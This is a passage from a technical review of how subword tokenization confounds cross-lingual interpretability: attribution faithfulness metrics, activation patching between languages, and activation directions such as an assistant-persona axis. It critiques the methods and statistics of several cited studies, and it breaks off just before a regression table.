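Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how that total is divided among words. Suppose a model calls a review negative only if the words *not* and *good* are both present. If each word is one token, SHAP gives each a score of 0.5. If the tokenizer splits *good* into four tokens and the model needs all of them, each of the five tokens gets 0.2, so the total for *good* rises to 0.8 and the score for *not* falls to 0.2. Integrated gradients gives the same scores if the output is the product of one number per token, each rising from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

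Merging the tokens before scoring avoids this. The widely used attribution library described in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) lets users define words or phrases as the units, so that the method removes or restores all of a word's tokens together. In the example, both words would again get 0.5. This works for methods that perturb the input, but it still requires deciding what counts as a word, which is easy in Spanish and harder in Chinese or Thai.

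Splitting words into more tokens may also make the scores harder to estimate, because a method that masks random sets of tokens must estimate more scores from the same number of masked texts. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that very fine tokenization may limit how well such a method can recover a faithful explanation, by analogy with dividing an image into ever smaller regions. It does not test this across languages.

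### What 20 percent of the tokens contains

The faithfulness tests need a rule for how many tokens go into the rationale, and researchers often take the top 20 percent. Tokenizers split rare and long words into more tokens than common ones, so the same share of tokens covers different content. If a tokenizer split every word into three tokens, the top 20 percent of tokens would still be 20 percent of the text.

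Suppose a ten-word English review is ten tokens long, and the top 20 percent of its tokens by attribution score are "dreadful" (0.6) and "slow" (0.2). Its translation has 15 tokens, including four for "dreadful" and one for "slow". If the score for "dreadful" is split evenly among its four tokens, the top 20 percent is now "slow" and two of those four, which total 0.5. If removing tokens lowers the output by the sum of their scores, comprehensiveness is 0.8 in English and 0.5 in the translation, so the explanation looks less faithful in the translation even though the model works identically.

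Fixing the number of tokens in a rationale distorts the result further. DeYoung and colleagues set this number to the average length of the rationales that people marked in each dataset. If the rationale had two tokens in both languages, the translated one would score only 0.35. They also proposed averaging scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens, which makes the result less dependent on one cut-off, but each cut-off is still measured in tokens.

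If the tests removed the two highest-scoring words and not tokens, both languages would get 0.8.

### Multilingual and monolingual models on the same text

*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) is the first direct study of tokenization and faithfulness. It compares multilingual models with monolingual ones within each of five languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi), but does not compare the languages with each other. The multilingual models are mBERT and XLM-R, and their counterparts are monolingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa. All are older models that classify text rather than write it.

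Zhao and Aletras used three tasks per language and five attribution methods: two based on attention, plus input times gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLift, which compares activations with those for a baseline. They count 2,400 evaluation cases, although four models, three tasks, five methods, four metrics and five languages multiply to 1,200. They divided every score by the score for randomly chosen tokens, so a result of 1 is no better than chance.

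The two model families gave opposite results. In French, comprehensiveness was higher for the monolingual RoBERTa (1.51) than for XLM-R (1.06), but lower for the monolingual BERT (1.06) than for mBERT (1.26). The gaps also depended on the size of the rationale. On sufficiency, mBERT beat the Spanish BERT by 0.236 when the rationale contained 10 percent of the tokens, but by only 0.027 when it contained 50 percent. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from the token budget.

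The multilingual models' rationales also had more pronouns, prepositions and articles, while the monolingual models' had more nouns and adjectives. Tokenization could explain this difference, because splitting a content word lowers its tokens in the ranking and lets short, unsplit words rise. Zhao and Aletras suspect that a monolingual model knows its language better, but the worked example produces the same pattern without any difference in knowledge.

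The gaps nearly vanished under "soft" versions of the two metrics, which disturb every token in proportion to its score and so need no budget. The largest average gap fell from 0.455 to 0.051. However, soft comprehensiveness was about 1.20 in English, 1.10 in French and 1.00 in Hindi for all four models, and it hardly varied between attribution methods. A metric this uniform within each language would hide real differences in faithfulness as well as false ones, so the drop is not good evidence that the budget was the whole problem.

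### Correlations from six points

Zhao and Aletras then checked whether the faithfulness gaps were related to the gaps between tokenizers. For English, Spanish and French, they subtracted the monolingual model's fertility and faithfulness from the multilingual model's.

| Multilingual minus monolingual | Fertility | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, English | +0.064 | +0.078 | +0.079 |
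| mBERT, Spanish | +0.086 | +0.123 | +0.168 |
| mBERT, French | +0.005 | +0.083 | +0.202 |
| XLM-R, English | +0.195 | −0.300 | −0.250 |
| XLM-R, Spanish | +0.119 | −0.240 | −0.099 |
| XLM-R, French | +0.186 | −0.236 | −0.434 |

The fertility gap correlates with the sufficiency gap at −0.86 and with the comprehensiveness gap at −0.91. The share of words that the tokenizer splits correlates with them at −0.86 and −0.79. The headings "RoBERTa" and "BERT" appear to be swapped in the published version of this table, since the text and the appendix both report the larger fertility gaps for XLM-R. The XLM-R rows also match the results for the large model, although the text refers to the base model. Using the base model's results hardly changes the correlations with fertility (−0.83 and −0.94).

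A more serious problem is that these six points form two clusters, one for each model family. Among the three mBERT rows, sufficiency tends to rise with fertility. The correlations mostly reflect differences between XLM-R and mBERT, which differ in much more than their tokenizers. XLM-R was trained on far more text, and it is at least 2.2 times the size of its monolingual counterparts, while mBERT can be as little as 1.5 times the size of its counterparts.

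Model size seems to matter independently of the tokenizer. When Zhao and Aletras replaced XLM-R with its larger version, which has the same tokenizer, the average sufficiency gap grew from −0.100 to −0.186, while the comprehensiveness gap stayed about the same.

They excluded Chinese because it has no spaces between words, and Hindi because it showed no substantial faithfulness gap. Excluding Hindi is hard to justify, since a case without a faithfulness gap is evidence about whether tokenizer gaps cause one. The Hindi RoBERTa averages 3.67 tokens per word, possibly because the GPT-2 rule splits words at vowel signs, while XLM-R averages 1.52. If splitting words into more tokens reduced faithfulness, XLM-R should score clearly higher, but the two models had almost equal comprehensiveness, 1.097 and 1.084. Adding both Hindi comparisons to the table lowers the correlations with fertility to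 −0.10 and −0.14, though one extreme value dominates those figures.

### Replacing the tokenizer in French

An experiment in the same study provides better evidence. Zhao and Aletras gave XLM-R the French RoBERTa's tokenizer and kept the rest of its weights. Tokens in both vocabularies kept their vectors, and each new token got a weighted average of the vectors of similar shared tokens. They also tested an English RoBERTa that other researchers had adapted to French with the same tokenizer. The table averages their results over the five attribution methods.

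| Model | Tokenizer | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | French | 1.24 | 1.51 |
| English RoBERTa, adapted | French | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| XLM-R, adapted | French | 1.19 | 1.37 |
| XLM-R | multilingual | 1.05 | 1.06 |

The new tokenizer closed about 70 percent of the gap between XLM-R and the French RoBERTa on both metrics. Since most of the network came from XLM-R, its size can't explain the improvement.

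But the exchange also replaced the vectors for many tokens, so it tested the tokenizer and the vectors together. The French tokenizer uses 1.35 tokens per word, 12 percent fewer than XLM-R's 1.53. That is a small change for such a large effect, so the new vectors, or which words the tokenizer splits, may matter more than the number of tokens. Zhao and Aletras chose French because it had the largest gap, and an extreme result is more likely than others to be partly due to chance. Nobody has yet reported the same exchange for Spanish or Hindi, or the reverse exchange, which would give the French model the multilingual tokenizer.

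### Random baselines in six languages

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, reach a different conclusion. They tested seven text-generating models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on sentiment classification in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. For each text, they kept only the top 20 percent of tokens by attention or gradient, the rationale, and measured how much of the original prediction survived. They did the same with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the rationale beats, so 50 percent is chance.

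They also handled the remaining tokens in two ways, deleting them or replacing them with tokens from other texts. The choice of method made a large difference in some cases. On one English task, Llama 3.2's win rate was 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement. If they had used only one method, they would have judged the same explanation either faithful or worse than random, depending on which one they chose.

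The table shows win rates for attention with deletion. The numbers in brackets are tokens per character relative to English.

| Model | French | German | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.8% (1.8) | 49.1% (2.0) | 65.4% (8.1) | 57.5% (10.7) |
| Mistral 7B | 53.5% (1.4) | 65.6% (1.5) | 53.1% (5.0) | 60.2% (5.7) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.9% (1.3) | 49.0% (1.4) | 53.7% (2.5) | 58.3% (4.2) |
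| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8% (1.3) | 39.1% (1.4) | 44.6% (2.5) | 49.1% (4.2) |

GPT-2 did well in Hindi, with 66 percent for the gradient method, despite using 8.1 times as many tokens. It did much worse than chance in French, where it used 1.8 times as many. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that tokenization does not predict faithfulness, although they still regard it as one factor among several.

The contrast is less reliable than it looks. Their analysis of different budgets gives 49.0 percent for GPT-2 in French, again with attention and 20 percent of the tokens. That is 33 points above the figure in the table and well outside its confidence interval of 11 to 20 percent. Counting per character also inflates the Chinese ratios. Adjusted to compare the same content, using the character counts of Petrov and colleagues, the ratio of 10.7 would be about 3.6.

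The comparison between the two Llama models is stronger evidence. They have the same tokenizer, but their win rates in French differ by 36 points, so the number of tokens is not the cause.

Random sets of equal size also don't make languages comparable. In a long text, a random 20 percent of the tokens includes the whole decisive word 20 percent of the time if the word is one token, but less than 0.2 percent of the time if it is four. A rationale that includes the whole word is therefore more likely to beat random sets in languages where words are split into more tokens, which could raise GPT-2's win rate in Hindi. The win rate could instead fall if dilution pushes some of the word's tokens out of the rationale. Using random sets of whole words would reduce this problem.

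### The same reviews in translation

The French, German and Hindi texts came from different datasets, so their content differed as well as their language. To control for this, Basu and Chakraborty machine-translated 200 English film reviews into French and German. GPT-2's win rate in French rose from 15.8 percent on the original texts to 37.6 percent on the translations, while in German it fell from 52.4 to 34.1 percent, which put French slightly ahead. They therefore don't rank the languages and claim only that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, language, dataset and removal method.

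On English reviews from the dataset used in the control, GPT-2 had a win rate of 60.6 percent. With the content held roughly constant, it therefore did worse in French and German, which both take more tokens. The paper does not discuss this difference. A tokenization effect could produce it, but GPT-2 also learned mostly from English and may not understand French or German reviews well. Even in English, it classified reviews with only 52 percent accuracy under the standard prompt, which is close to guessing, so it is hard to say what a faithful explanation of its answers would contain.

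### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly answer different questions. Zhao and Aletras compared models with different tokenizers while keeping the language and text the same. Basu and Chakraborty compared languages, so the tokenizer's effect is mixed with the effects of content, script and the model's proficiency in each language. The choice of tokenizer could change how faithful explanations are in French and still be a poor predictor of whether they are more faithful in French or Hindi.

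The two studies conflict only if both are read strongly. Zhao and Aletras write that differences in tokenization primarily drive the faithfulness gaps, but one exchange in French and six clustered points can't establish that. The *ICE* results are evidence against token counts as a general explanation, but they don't show that tokenization has no effect. Models that differ only in their tokenizer, such as those in *TokSuite*, would be better suited to settle this, especially if the tests removed whole words.

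### Comparing aligned words

Another approach is to compare the scores of words that are translations of each other. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) gave mBERT and XLM-R an English sentence and its translation, then matched the words with an alignment program. When several words matched one English word, they added those words' scores, so the combined score of German *20* and *Uhr* was compared with the score of *8pm*. Their measure is the rank correlation between the English scores and the matched scores, which doesn't require removing tokens or setting a budget.

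The result depended heavily on how the numbers for each word were combined into one score. For input times gradient, the correlation was 0.06 with the average, which lets positive and negative values cancel, and 0.72 with the length of the vector, which is never negative. For integrated gradients, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.61. Vector length isn't necessarily more faithful just because its correlations are higher. It loses completeness, and non-negative scores may agree across languages partly because long, finely split words in one language often have long translations.

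Correlations were lower for Thai, Swahili and Urdu than for Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, and they rose with the models' accuracy in each language (r = 0.83). As in the other studies, the languages in which the model performs worst are usually also the ones its tokenizer splits most. A low correlation could also reflect a real difference in which words the model relies on in the two languages.

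Comparisons within one language avoid most of these problems. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) kept the input text the same and changed only the language in which a model had to explain its answer. The model also quoted the parts of the input it had relied on. In a reasoning task with Hindi inputs, removing the parts that Qwen2.5-7B quoted changed its answer in 71.9 percent of cases when it explained in Hindi and 46.1 percent when it explained in English. Both conditions used the same Hindi tokens, so the drop can't come from a change in tokenization.

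Shorter quotations don't easily explain that drop, because they should also have made the quoted parts less able to support the answer alone. The share of answers that survived on the quoted parts instead rose from 25.3 to 38.7 percent. The English removal figure of 65.7 percent can't be compared with the Hindi 71.9 percent in the same way, because it comes from different tokens and possibly from quotations that cover a different share of the text.

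## Activation patching when token positions do not correspond

Attribution assigns scores to parts of an input, but it doesn't show where in the network the model processes them. Researchers usually study that with activation patching, in which they copy an activation (the vector at one token position and layer) from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. Patching between languages can test whether a model processes *France* and its Japanese translation in the same way. But the researcher has to choose a position to copy the activation to, and the translation often has no position that clearly corresponds to the original one.

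### Three runs and a premise

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
2. **Altered run.** The model reads "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the altered prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the saved one from the same position and layer.

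If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied activation carried something that the answer depends on. To measure this, let $D$ be the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome":

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{altered}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the altered run and 2 in the patched run. Recovery is then 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch did not change $D$, and 1 means it fully restored $D$ to its clean value.

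Activation patching assumes that each token position has the same role in both prompts. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing key words with similar ones that have the same number of tokens. This is feasible when replacing one landmark's English name with another's, but translating a prompt usually changes both the number of tokens and the word order.

### One question in English and Japanese

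In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used prompts in six languages about capital cities. The Japanese prompt puts the country first. If a tokenizer splits フランス (*Furansu*, "France") in two, an English prompt about Italy and a Japanese one about France would both have five tokens.

| Position | English | Japanese | Meaning of the Japanese token |
|---|---|---|---|
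| 1 | The | フラ (*fura*) | first part of "France" |
| 2 | capital | ンス (*nsu*) | second part of "France" |
| 3 | of | の (*no*) | "of", placed after the country |
| 4 | Italy | 首都 (*shuto*) | "capital" |
| 5 | is | は (*wa*) | marks the topic |

A researcher may want to test whether patching in an activation from an English prompt can make a model answer "Rome" to a Japanese question. Even if the two prompts have the same number of tokens, tokens at the same position don't necessarily correspond.

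| Copy from English | To Japanese | Is the patch well defined? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, *Italy* | 4, *shuto* | No. The country replaces the word for "capital". |
| 4, *Italy* | 1, *fura* | No. The Japanese position has seen only half the name. |
| 4, *Italy* | 2, *nsu* | Partly. Both have seen a whole country name, but only the English position has also seen *capital*. |
| 2, *capital* | 4, *shuto* | Partly. The words match, but only the Japanese position has seen a country. |
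| 5, *is* | 5, *wa* | Yes. Both have seen the whole question and come just before the answer. |

These differences follow from the way the model updates its activations. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, describe each update as an addition. If $a_{i,j}$ is the activation at position $i$ after layer $j$, then

$$a_{i,j} = a_{i,j-1} + f_j(a_{1,j-1},\, a_{2,j-1},\, \dots,\, a_{i,j-1})$$

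The function $f_j$ uses only positions 1 to $i$. The activation at *fura* is therefore the same whether the word turns out to be *furansu* ("France") or *furamingo* ("flamingo"). In a split word, only the last token's activation can depend on the whole word.

Even the patch from *Italy* to *nsu* is hard to interpret. Because *capital* comes before *Italy* in the English prompt, the English activation may already contain "capital of Italy", or "Rome" itself, whereas the Japanese activation at *nsu* can contain nothing about capitals. A successful patch might therefore transfer the answer instead of the country.

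### How fragments become a word

At layer 0, before any attention, the activation at *nsu* represents only that token, which also ends the Japanese words for "dance" and "chance". Later layers have to bring in *fura* from the previous position. *Italy* is one token and needs no such step. Patching the activation at *Italy* into the same early layer at *nsu* can therefore replace a fragment with a complete word. If the model seems to recognise countries a few layers later in Japanese, the cause may be the extra layers it needs to assemble the word. That delay would be a real effect of tokenization, but not evidence of a separate Japanese mechanism.

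The evidence on when models combine a subject's tokens is mostly indirect. Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models retrieve facts in their middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda re-examined this proposal in GPT-2 XL. The patching effect at that token peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added random noise to the subject, but the peak largely disappeared when they swapped in another subject. The model may still combine the subject's tokens at the last one, but the choice of altered prompt strongly affects which layers seem to matter.

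Dumas and colleagues made Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, translate a different word by replacing only the activations at the original word's last token from layer 15 onward. A word must therefore be available at its last token by about that layer. The experiment doesn't show how much earlier the model combined the word's tokens, or whether words with more tokens need more layers.

### The last token of the word

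In that experiment, Dumas and colleagues matched words by their last tokens and ignored the position numbers. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a word to translate. One prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The team copied the activation at the last token of the German word to the last token of the French word, in every layer from a chosen starting layer onward. With any starting layer from 0 to 15, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book".

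They then averaged the activations for one concept over five source languages: German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. This raised the probability of the right Chinese word, even though the average should have been hard to use if each language had its own version of the concept. Averaging over different example translations within one language pair did not raise it, so the gain didn't come only from averaging out noise. Five other models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, gave the same result. Since the words and their tokens differed, this is good evidence that each model represents simple concepts in a way that is shared across languages.

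In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) reused the design to compare Indian languages in their own scripts with the same languages in Latin letters. They copied activations for Hindi words into prompts that asked Gemma 2 9B to translate from Malayalam into Italian. Over 200 samples, the two scripts gave nearly identical results, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) below 0.01. The divergence was also below 0.01 when they averaged activations over several Indian languages. This suggests that the last-token rule works with different ways of splitting a word, although an average over 200 samples could hide failures on the most finely split words.

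Patching only a word's last token leaves its earlier tokens unchanged. After a patch at *nsu*, later positions can still attend to *fura* and recover part of "France". This remaining information can reduce the patch's effect, and there is more of it in languages whose words have more tokens.

Tokenization also affects scoring, because Dumas et al. and Zhou et al. count only the first token of the expected word. If a tokenizer split Japanese into single bytes, "Rome" (ローマ) and "Paris" (パリ) would begin with the same two bytes and get the same score. Dumas et al. excluded cases where the words they tracked shared a first token, but with a byte-level split, that rule would exclude many Japanese pairs.

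### Patching a span of layers

Zhou and colleagues used the last-token rule with models that had each learned a single language and had separate tokenizers. English activations could not be patched directly into the German model, for example, so they first found a rotation that mapped the activations of English sentences onto those of their translations. They then patched rotated English activations into the French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, using 30 countries and 870 pairs of different countries per language.

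In a preliminary test, the team patched one layer at the last token of the prompt. Even when the donor (the run that supplies the activation) came from the same model, the log-probability of the donor's answer rose by only about 0.07, making that answer about 7 percent more likely. The team then moved the patch to the last token of the country name and applied it at every layer from a starting layer to the end of the network. They counted a patch as successful if it made the donor's answer more likely.

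| Donor | Success over the five languages |
|---|---|
| Same model and language | 76–98% |
| English, rotated | 66–85% |
| Random, with the statistics of real activations | about 50% |
| English, not rotated | below 50% |

The rotated activations clearly carry information about the country. The paper describes its 85 percent result for German as flipped predictions, but a trial counted as a success whenever the donor's capital became more likely, even if the model did not give it as the answer. The team also chose the best starting layer for each language from the same results. With a fixed start at layer 2, German scored 79.7 percent.

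The comparison with the failed test is less informative because both the position and the number of layers changed. Single-layer patches at the last token do sometimes work. In Llama 2 7B, Dumas and colleagues found that they transferred both the concept and the output language from about layer 16 onward. Patching a span of layers stops later layers from restoring the original word at that position, but it makes it harder to tell which layer's activation mattered.

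### Positions that the template fixes

Researchers can also avoid matching words across languages by patching a token in the prompt's template. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, used multiple-choice questions, so the ends of the prompts line up across languages and the model always answers with a Latin letter. They took reading-test questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, and copied the English activation at the last or second-to-last token into the run in the other language.

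Of the 148 such questions in Italian, a patch at the second-to-last token in layer 14 corrected 68.9 percent. The English activation might have contained only the correct letter and not the question's meaning, so the team also patched in an activation from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. Of the 148 questions, 41.2 percent were corrected only by the matching question's activation. Another 27.7 percent, or two fifths of all the corrections, were also corrected by the unrelated one, so they are not evidence of shared meaning. At the last token in the last layer, the patch corrected almost every question because it replaced the vector from which the model computes its answer.

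Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, show that a patch at a template position can suggest a shared mechanism where there is none. They paired a translation direction in which a model translated a sentence well with one in which it translated the same content badly. Each prompt ended with the target language's name and a colon, and they copied the activation at that last token from the good run to the bad one. They tested 22 pairs of translation directions, and nine pairs of languages for reading comprehension, on Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

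They compared four donors: the good run on the same sentence, a good run on a different sentence, the average of the good runs, and the average difference between good and bad runs, which they added to the existing activation. The table gives results for Gemma on language pairs where the good direction was into English. The score, chrF++, measures overlap with a reference translation, here in English, on a scale from 0 to 100.

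| Layer patched | Gain, same sentence | Gain, different sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 17 | 36.1 | 31.8 |

The jump at layer 16 occurred because the patch switched the output to English, and even the wrong English sentence overlaps more with an English reference than text in another language does. A donor with a different meaning produced the same gain. Testing only the first donor would have made the jump look like evidence that the sentence's meaning had transferred between languages. Having the right sentence helped only from layer 17. The other two models showed the same order, at layers 18 and 19 in Qwen and 13 and 14 in Llama, although in Llama the right sentence already had a small advantage at layer 13.

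The reading test is weaker evidence for content at layer 17. Accuracy there was 71 percent with a donor from the same question and 26 percent, about chance, with a donor from another question. But the other question usually had a different correct letter, so the result would be the same if the activation held only the letter. Using donors with the same correct letter, as Ravisankar and colleagues did, would separate the two explanations. The translation test doesn't depend on letters. When both directions had the same target language, the right sentence improved the score by 1.79 points at layer 17 and a different sentence lowered it by 2.35.

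Patching at a template position also can't show how the model processed a particular word. It captures only the information that has reached the end of the prompt, so it can't show whether the model failed to assemble a Khmer word from its tokens or assembled the word and then failed to use it.

### Counting backwards from the end

Long texts have few template positions. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They matched positions by counting back from the last token of the written reasoning, from −1 to −500. They used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into a small number of active features. Where a feature was active in both languages, they copied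 its strength from one run to the other and measured how much the prediction at the end of the reasoning changed.

Counting backwards works well only near the end. If the French premiums on news text also held for mathematics, 500 French tokens would cover as much content as about 355 English tokens in Gemma 3 and 316 in Llama 3. The mismatch would grow from three or four tokens at −10 to about 145 in Gemma 3 and 184 in Llama 3 at −500. The models also wrote a separate solution in each language, so the steps might differ even if the token counts were equal.

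Gemma 3 4B shared 87 to 96 percent of its active features between languages, while Llama 3.2 3B shared only 4 to 6 percent. Misaligned token positions could lower both figures, but the misalignment is similar in the two models, so it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Bogdanov and Huang used a different problem as one control donor and the right features with their strengths shuffled as another. In 25 of 28 comparisons, the matching problem changed the prediction less than the control did, as it should if the shared features represent the problem. One exception was Gemma with an ordinary autoencoder, where a different problem changed the prediction slightly less than the matching one (0.0081 against 0.0088 per feature), so high sharing in that case is not evidence of shared reasoning. The researchers also found that many of the most consistently shared features responded to punctuation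 at the end of a sentence or to phrases that introduce an answer. The strongest features were close to the end of the reasoning, where counting backwards is most accurate but much of the text is formulaic.

The study kept only problems that a model had solved in all six languages, which left from 60 of 250 problems for Llama to 202 for Qwen3 4B. It therefore can't show whether sharing breaks down when a model fails in one language.

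In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) summed activations over the tokens of each sentence instead of matching positions. They compared the 32 most influential features for concepts such as plural or past tense, and up to half were the same in different languages. Summing avoids misaligned patches but loses information about where in the sentence the model used each feature.

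### When a patch has no effect

Suppose the researcher copies the activation at "Italy" to position 4 of the Japanese prompt and the model still answers "Paris". This does not show that the two languages lack a shared mechanism. Position 4 holds the word for "capital", and copying "Italy" there from another Japanese prompt would probably fail too. Patching from a prompt in the same language, with the position chosen by the same rule, shows how much the patch could achieve at best.

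Zhou and colleagues included such a donor when they extended their test to other kinds of facts. The table shows success rates for patches into the German model. The last column gives the result of the recovery formula, with the random donor set to 0 and the German donor set to 1.

| Fact | German donor | Rotated English donor | Random donor | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% | 0.64 |
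| Country of a city | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% | 0.59 |
| Continent of a country | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% | 0.58 |
| City of a landmark | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% | 0.58 |
| Author of a work | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% | 0.80 |

Relative to the German donor's success, which sets the limit, the English activations transferred authors best, though with only 132 pairs that lead is uncertain. Their raw success was lowest for authors, but the German donor also did badly on them, so the low figure is not evidence that English and German represent authors differently. The German donor may have done badly because titles often span several words and the last token holds too little of the title, or because the small German model does not know the author. The random donor's success ranged from 5 to 49 percent, so 50 percent is not a reliable baseline.

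Even a patch at a well-matched position can fail to change a property of the output that the activation represents. In Gemma, Qian and Scherrer found features at the last token that clearly distinguished closely related target languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, but copying the whole activation switched the output between Swedish and Nynorsk in at most 12 percent of cases. They warn that other positions may carry the signal, or that changing it may require patching several layers at once.

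## Directions and features averaged over tokens

To study a general trait, such as acting as a helpful assistant, researchers average a model's activations over many texts and look for a direction that corresponds to the trait. They use such directions to monitor models and change their behaviour. If the direction differs between English and Swahili, the model may represent the trait differently in the two languages. The difference may also arise because the two averages cover different mixtures of whole words and word fragments.

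### A direction as a difference of means

The usual method needs a set $A$ of texts that show the trait and a set $B$ of texts that do not. The direction is the difference between their mean activations:

$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common, such as the language they are written in. Each text $x$ contributes one vector $h(x)$ from a chosen layer. Some researchers take the activation at a single position, such as the last token of a prompt. Others average over all $n$ tokens of the text, which is called mean pooling:

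$$h(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

The magnitude of $d$ measures how far apart the two sets are. Researchers compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions almost always have a cosine near 0. Adding $d$ to a model's activations while the model runs, which is called steering, should strengthen the trait.

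### How fragments could change the average

Suppose an English answer has ten words of one token each, and four of them carry the trait with a strength of 1. The average strength per token is 0.4. The same answer in another language also has ten words, but each takes three tokens, and only the last token of a word carries the trait, because the model can't recognise the word before then. Now 4 tokens of 30 carry it and the average is 0.13, although the model treats the words the same way.

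Every estimated direction contains a part unrelated to the trait, such as random error or a chance difference in the fragments that the two sets of texts use. If this part is the same size in both languages, it affects the direction more in the language where the trait's contribution is smaller. A smaller magnitude alone would not change the direction.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
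| Tokens | 10 | 30 |
| Tokens that carry the trait | 4 | 4 |
| Average strength of the trait | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Unrelated part, at right angles | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cosine with the true direction | 0.97 | 0.80 |

If the unrelated parts also differ between the languages, the cosine between the two estimates is about 0.78 (0.97 × 0.80), even when the model represents the trait identically in both languages.

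The effect occurs only if some tokens carry less of the trait than others. If all three fragments of a word carried the trait at full strength, 12 of 30 tokens would carry it and the average would still be 0.4. A persona may well be present at nearly every token of an answer, and pooling would then do little harm.

### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make them play other characters. In 2026, Lu and colleagues studied the direction between these two states in a model's activations, using English, and named it the Assistant Axis. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris computed this direction separately in 31 languages for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They used a language model to translate 50 questions and 30 roles, such as prisoner and shaman. Qwen3 answered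 the questions in each role and without a role. A second model scored how fully each role-playing answer stayed in character, and the team kept only those with the top score. They averaged the activations at layer 32 over each answer's tokens, then subtracted the mean for role-playing answers from the mean for answers given without a role.

The cosine similarity between each language's axis and the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, tended to have axes that were more similar to the English one (rank correlation 0.774) and larger in magnitude (0.904).

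| Share of Common Crawl | Mean similarity to English | Role-play answers with the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 0.846 | 82% |
| 0.1–1% | 0.777 | 68% |
| Below 0.1% | 0.577 | 38% |

Random error explains little of the low similarity between English and Swahili. Two English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. If the errors are independent, they multiply the true similarity by √(0.969 × 0.886), or about 0.93, so correcting for them would raise the English-Swahili figure only from 0.378 to 0.41. However, repeating the runs can't reveal errors that recur every time, such as those caused by a bad translation or by the way the tokenizer splits Swahili.

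The axes also have much in common. The team used a method that finds the words a direction makes a model more likely to produce. The first word it selected was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages.

### The checks on pooling

Yoo and colleagues tested several other explanations. Three of these tests are less decisive than they look.

The judge's filter left fewer role-playing answers in languages with little web text, which makes their averages noisier. Without the filter, the correlations with web share barely changed, at 0.774 for similarity and 0.908 for magnitude. But the unfiltered role-playing set also includes answers in which the model never left its assistant role. These answers move the two means closer together, most of all in languages where the model role-plays badly, so removing the filter introduces a different bias.

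To control for response length, the team cut every answer to its first 96 tokens. They report the results only for the model's ordinary answers, not for the axis itself. For those answers, the correlation between web share and similarity to English rose from 0.865 to 0.870, and the correlation between web share and magnitude fell from 0.607 to 0.580. Answers cut to the same number of tokens still contain different amounts of content across languages. At Serval's premium of 4.56 for Hindi with the Qwen3 tokenizer, 96 Hindi tokens cover about as much as 21 English ones.

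Activation size also varies by language, from 123 for Greek to 184 for Chinese, and tends to be larger in languages with more web text. Dividing each axis by this size lowered the correlation between an axis's magnitude and the language's share of web text from 0.904 to 0.820, so scale accounts for a small part of that trend. Scale can't affect the cosines, which don't depend on magnitude.

Fertility is the control most directly related to tokenization. On its own, it had a rank correlation of −0.875 with similarity to English, stronger than web share's, and −0.755 with magnitude. The team then put fertility and web share into one regression. The coefficients below are standardised, so each gives the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

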